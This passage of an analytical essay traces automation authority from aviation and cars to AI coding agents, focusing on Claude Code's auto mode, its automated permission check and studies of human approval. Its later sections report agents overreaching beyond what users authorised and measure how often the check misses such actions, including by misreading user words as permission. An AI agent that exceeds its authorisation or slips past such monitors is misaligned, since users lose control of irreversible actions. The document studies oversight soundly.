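Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman made the best-known case for adaptable automation in 2007, arguing that a person should be able to delegate to automation much as a supervisor delegates to trained staff. Their model was a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a familiar play by name and leave the details to the players, or change some details when there is time. Similarly, the operator of several uncrewed aircraft might order a search of an area, specify a route for one aircraft and leave the rest to the software.

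Miller and Parasuraman accepted the effort of delegating in exchange for predictability. People who assign a task themselves know who is doing it, while those working with an adaptive system may have to keep checking. People can also delegate during a quiet period, before they are overloaded. This partly answers Rouse's objection that busy people can't arrange their own help, but it doesn't help when nobody foresees the overload.

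A system can also suggest a transfer of control and let the person decide, which is a form of management by consent. Vogl and colleagues compared this voluntary handoff with a forced one, in which the software switched tasks itself and the aviator couldn't reverse the change. They also varied whether a panel explained the system's workload estimate and thresholds. Each of the 24 aviators flew a ten-minute session under each of the four combinations. The automation performed most tasks at about 80% of a perfect score.

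| Handoff and display | Understanding | Prediction | Radio task score | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, no explanation | 70% | 21% | 48 | 61 |
| Voluntary, no explanation | 85% | 36% | 62 | 62 |
| Forced, with explanation | 57% | 72% | 41 | 62 |
| Voluntary, with explanation | 82% | 54% | 77 | 60 |

The aviators understood the situation much better and did better on the radio task when they made the switches themselves. Part of the gain in understanding may be trivial, though, because one question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and someone who approved each change can answer that more easily.

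With voluntary handoffs, the aviators also spent 13% of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 26% when it was not. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. But the automation was far from perfect, so less checking could equally be the start of complacency.

The conclusions about explanations are less secure. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the explanation panel raised workload and worsened both understanding and prediction, and they recommend leaving it out of demanding operations. Yet the average prediction score was 63% with explanations and 29% without. They base their workload finding mainly on multitasking efficiency and responses to the warning lights, but under the scoring rule in their report, the printed averages for both were better with explanations. The aviators' workload ratings hardly differed. The recommendation to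 leave out the panel therefore needs stronger support, but the case for voluntary handoffs doesn't depend on it.

Bailey's students found control burdensome, while the Army's aviators benefited from it. This may be because the students had to monitor their own performance and decide when to act, whereas the aviators could wait for a suggestion. Suggestions would not help someone who had lost consciousness or was too busy to see them, and Vogl and colleagues would still allow forced switching in emergencies.

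### From experiments to actual use

*Teaming with Technology*, Johnson's meta-analysis of experiments published since 2000, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These results are more favourable than those of the NASA experiments, but the meta-analysis addressed a broader question.

The analysis counted switching by either the machine or the user as adaptive, and accepted either fixed automation or manual work as the comparison. Almost any competent automation should reduce workload compared with manual work, whether or not it adapts. To show that adaptation itself helps, an experiment has to hold the total amount of automation constant, as the yoked design did. The number of such experiments matters more than the total number in the analysis. Pooling small studies reduces random error, but it can't correct for comparisons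 that don't isolate the effect of adaptation, or recover null results that researchers never published.

Later writers can also describe results more positively than the original findings support. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists the published version of Bailey's work among studies showing that adaptive automation improves performance, workload, awareness and skill. The EEG experiment, however, found no significant improvement in performance or workload over the yoked controls.

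A review for the NRC in 2020 found few adaptive systems in operation outside research. Reactor designers would have to show that operators can work safely in each combination of manual and automatic functions and during every transition between combinations. With five functions, there are 32 combinations, and training a crew in all of them would take considerable work. Researchers in air traffic control are also still exploring the idea. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues (2026) describe a digital assistant that adapts to changes in demand and is meant to keep controllers engaged and in charge.

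Most adaptive systems that have entered service respond to critical events, such as an approaching missile or an imminent collision with the ground. They don't need to estimate the operator's mental state, but they raise the problem of what should happen when the operator's actions conflict with the system's.

### When the machine takes over

Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that always giving the person final authority, as many engineers think we should, can be unsafe when time is short. One of his examples was an engine failure during take-off. Before each flight, the crew calculates the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway. If an engine fails well below that speed, the pilot has time to judge whether to stop, but if it fails just below it, hesitating for even a second can make the plane overrun the runway.

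Inagaki used probability models to show that neither the pilot nor the computer should have authority throughout. The better choice depends on how likely each is to be right and whether the pilot can still respond in time. Close to the critical speed, the computer may need to act without asking the pilot. To reduce surprise, Inagaki and his colleagues proposed a step between levels 6 and 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer announces its action while carrying it out, without waiting for a veto.

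Giving a machine the authority to act requires a lack of time for people to respond, a trustworthy trigger, and an action that does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. A lack of time is not enough by itself. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about 15 seconds, and the computer was wrong.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft meets these conditions well. The US Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares an automatic escape manoeuvre with a digital map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to run out of room for that manoeuvre, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it, and gets control back once the danger has passed.

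The system acts so late that an alert pilot would normally have acted already, so pilots can fly low without constant interference. When it does take over, the pilot is often disoriented or has passed out in a tight turn. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness and dived towards the ground while his instructor shouted at him to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft up. He would have died if the system had needed his consent, because he couldn't have given it. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least a dozen pilots.

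The Boeing 737 MAX is the opposing case. Its manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system (MCAS) was also meant to intervene without the pilots' approval. If the nose pointed too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

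MCAS failed at several points in the control loop. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two, so one bad reading could activate it. It then moved a powerful control surface, and could do so again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. No cockpit indicator showed that MCAS was active, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

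Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the tail's motors. Boeing had assumed that they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but at their speed aerodynamic forces made the tail extremely hard to move by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

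After the crashes, Boeing made MCAS compare readings from both sensors and act only once for each event. It also limited the system's authority so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. MCAS still acts without the pilots' approval, but the changes make it less likely to act wrongly and easier to counter when it does.

### When the person overrides the machine

An override lets a person correct the automation's mistakes, but a person can also mistakenly override automation that is working correctly. The NTSB found that a Tesla driver in a 2026 crash in Texas had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. George McGee had done the same in Key Largo.

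A driver may press the accelerator to get out of danger, out of impatience, or because they have mistaken it for the brake, and the pedal sends much the same signal each time. A car that always responds to the pedal will sometimes accelerate when the driver meant to brake, but one that sometimes overrides it may trap a driver who has seen something the sensors missed.

Let *u* be the chance that an override is a mistake, *M* the loss from obeying a mistaken one and *S* the loss from refusing a sound one. Refusing is better on average when u·M > (1 − u)·S, which gives

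u > S ÷ (M + S)

Suppose a parked car faces a shop window and the driver floors the accelerator. If refusing a correct command does 1 unit of harm through delay and obeying a mistaken one does 100, the car should refuse whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1%. If the car is instead on a level crossing with a train approaching, refusing a correct command could be as deadly as obeying a mistaken one, so the car should obey unless a mistake is more likely than not. The car has to tell these situations apart even though the driver presses the pedal the same way in both.

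Regulators have started with sudden acceleration from a standstill, which is easier to prevent than acceleration at motorway speed. Japan will require new cars with automatic transmissions to limit it when an obstacle is close by, beginning with models introduced from 2028. At motorway speed, a car that failed to detect a stopped vehicle would have no basis for limiting acceleration, because its sensors would indicate that the road was clear.

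## AI software agents that run until someone interrupts

The user of a coding agent types a request such as "fix the login page", and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, gets stuck or is interrupted. Most commands are harmless, but a wrong one can wipe a database or publish a password. A command may take effect in a fraction of a second, so someone watching can stop the agent from continuing but often can't stop the command itself. The user can reliably block a harmful command only if the agent needs approval before running it.

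Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, at first asked the user to approve each command and file change, which is management by consent. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default so that the agent continues without asking unless an automated check blocks an action or the user interrupts. For the user, this is management by exception. Risky actions still need approval beforehand, but from other software instead of the user.

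*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability, and describes five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In Claude Code, changing one setting moves the user most of the way from approver to observer without changing the AI model.

### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August, except for users who had fixed a default of their own. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

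1. Actions that only read information go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Almost everything else, including most commands, goes to an AI model that compares the action with a list of dangerous types of action and with what the user asked for. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one flagged.
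4. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) and the agent prepares to delete branches on a shared server, the check should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

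The last step is a kind of takeover request, because a user who may not have approved anything for an hour has to start judging actions in an evidently unusual session. Anthropic's experiment did not test how well people do this.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that people stop reading permission requests when they get too many, which is known as approval fatigue. It reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

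The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but users may reject a plan because they want something different built, which has little to do with how closely they would read a command.

Users' settings are better evidence that permission requests had become a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. An automated check would add a safeguard to those sessions, since they had no permission requests for it to replace.

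Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their decisions about letting an agent act depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, and how familiar they were with the agent. How closely they checked also depended on time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. If a tired user clicks "don't ask again" to get on with the job, the software wrongly treats that click as a stable preference.

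### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to find out how often people catch a dangerous request. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study and answered permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run anything.

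The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

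Letting either the tester or the check block a command would stop 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The share stopped would rise from 89.0% to 89.6%. If each tester answered 50 requests, a number chosen for illustration, stopping those six would take about 52,650 answers, or nearly 8,800 per extra command stopped.

The testers and the check also tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The tester therefore added little as a second reviewer, like the second student in Skitka's pairs.

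The number of commands blocked also depends on whether the user or the check makes the final decision. If a user had to confirm each of the check's blocks, and behaved as the testers did, only 137 commands would stay blocked. A warning that the check had flagged the command would presumably make people examine it more closely, but the experiment did not include one. Auto mode partly avoids the problem by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way but sometimes asks the user to authorise the action.

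A high catch rate would mean little if the check also blocked most safe commands. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers or the check stopped in this experiment, but in an earlier test the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

People who click "approve" out of habit, like Dunlap's operators of uncrewed aircraft, still have to do the work of clicking, but their consent no longer protects against inattention.

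### Would people do better if asked less often?

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's blocking rate stayed the same. This decline fits the older laboratory finding that people monitor a consistent machine less closely as a session goes on. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, though, because the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

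The testers had little reason to care about the outcome because they were not working on their own code. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm, and others may not have recognised the danger. Developers might look more closely when their own work is at risk, so the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often they catch dangerous commands in their own projects. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and had a commercial interest in an agent that runs for longer without interruption.

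People performed much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that went further than they should have. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven, and those working with an automated reviewer let through 46%. The first group's 60% block rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers.

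One likely reason is that about two in five of the requests were bad, instead of one in a whole session. The studies of road scenes found that people often overlook rare hazards. Eighteen requests also leave little time for people to tire. If Anthropic's testers had blocked 60% of the 116 commands that the check missed, the check and the testers together would have stopped about 96% of the dangerous commands. The real figure would probably have been lower, because the missed commands seem to have been the hardest to recognise.

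Asking people less often may not be enough, though. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance that settled some actions and referred others back to them. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions referred to them. Each person's rules determined which actions were referred, so this rate doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless. But this arrangement also blocked less overreach in total than either of the other two, so people who are spared routine questions don't necessarily answer the remaining ones well.

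### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from when the agent still asked for approval before acting by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

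Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. If so, the change is an exception to the usual pattern, in which people check a machine less as they come to trust it.

However, counting only interruptions leaves out refusals. A user who approves each step can also stop the agent by refusing a request. If a turn involves ten requests and the user refuses 3% of them at random, about 26% of turns will include at least one refusal. If the same user switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9% of turns, interruptions have risen, but the share of turns with any intervention has fallen by well over half. With only three requests per turn, refusals and interruptions together would still affect about 13% of a new user's turns.

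Users also often interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, they gave missing technical information or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who were unhappy with the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

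Developers seem to correct software agents mostly after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, and in response to another 45.7% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. An AI model classified the responses, and developers who volunteer their logs may not be typical.

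In the student experiment reported in *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), 160 people registered for exams by hand, with a suggestion they could edit, or with a choice the system made for them. The share of people who intervened did not differ significantly between the versions, but people intervened fewer times with the two automated ones. "Intervention" meant something different in the manual version, where each edit counted as one even though editing was how people did the task. The lower count is therefore not evidence that people supervised the automation less.

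### How much the automated check misses

The check fails silently when it misses a dangerous action. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

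Outside researchers have found higher miss rates on harder material. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to cancel an old job when several similar jobs were running. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues say that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made the permitted and forbidden targets very similar. The check's miss rate therefore depends on the kind of work.

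In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 682 programming tasks in which an agent could easily do harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. The difference only roughly measures the benefit of auto mode, because they replaced the AI model behind its check with another company's and ran the two conditions in different software.

Wu and colleagues trace many misses to the check judging a command only by its text. The same command may clear temporary files in one project and delete source code in another, depending on how each project's files define it. A person reading the same text would have the same difficulty, much as the Patriot crews could not identify an aircraft from a display that had already mislabelled it. Wu and colleagues' system reduced harm to 6.7% by running each command in an isolated copy of the project and judging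 the resulting changes before keeping them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are percentages of flagged sessions, they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose that six in every 10,000 sessions are harmful in each mode, and that for every 10,000 sessions the system flags 100 in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, including all the harmful ones. The rates would then be 6% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

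### Undoing mistakes afterwards

Programmers can undo much of what a coding agent does, whereas a driver can't undo a collision. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its general programming interface appeared to be irreversible. The ability to undo mistakes is the strongest reason to let software agents act without asking where it would be reckless to let a car or a missile system do so. But someone has to find a mistake before it can be undone, so much of the supervisor's job moves from approving actions to reviewing finished work.

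Programmers often miss an agent's silent defects. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners caught 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, which fits the older finding that practice with automation does not prevent complacency. The better results of advanced programmers fit less well with evidence that experts are complacent too, perhaps because finding a defect requires understanding the code as well as looking in the right place.

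Programmers who resolved a defect spent 62% of their time on the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which leaves little record. An employer who judges supervision by counting clicks, messages or interruptions could therefore rank the most careful reviewers last.

Baumann and colleagues found that the agent wrote virtually all of the code that developers kept in under 20% of sessions in February 2026 and in over 50% in recent months. In such sessions, developers kept 65% of the agent's code, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. They may have kept more because it was better or because they checked it less. But an automated scan found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line as in code that people wrote alone, which makes it harder to believe that the code was better. A program with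 a security weakness can run normally for months, so nothing prompts its owner to undo the change.
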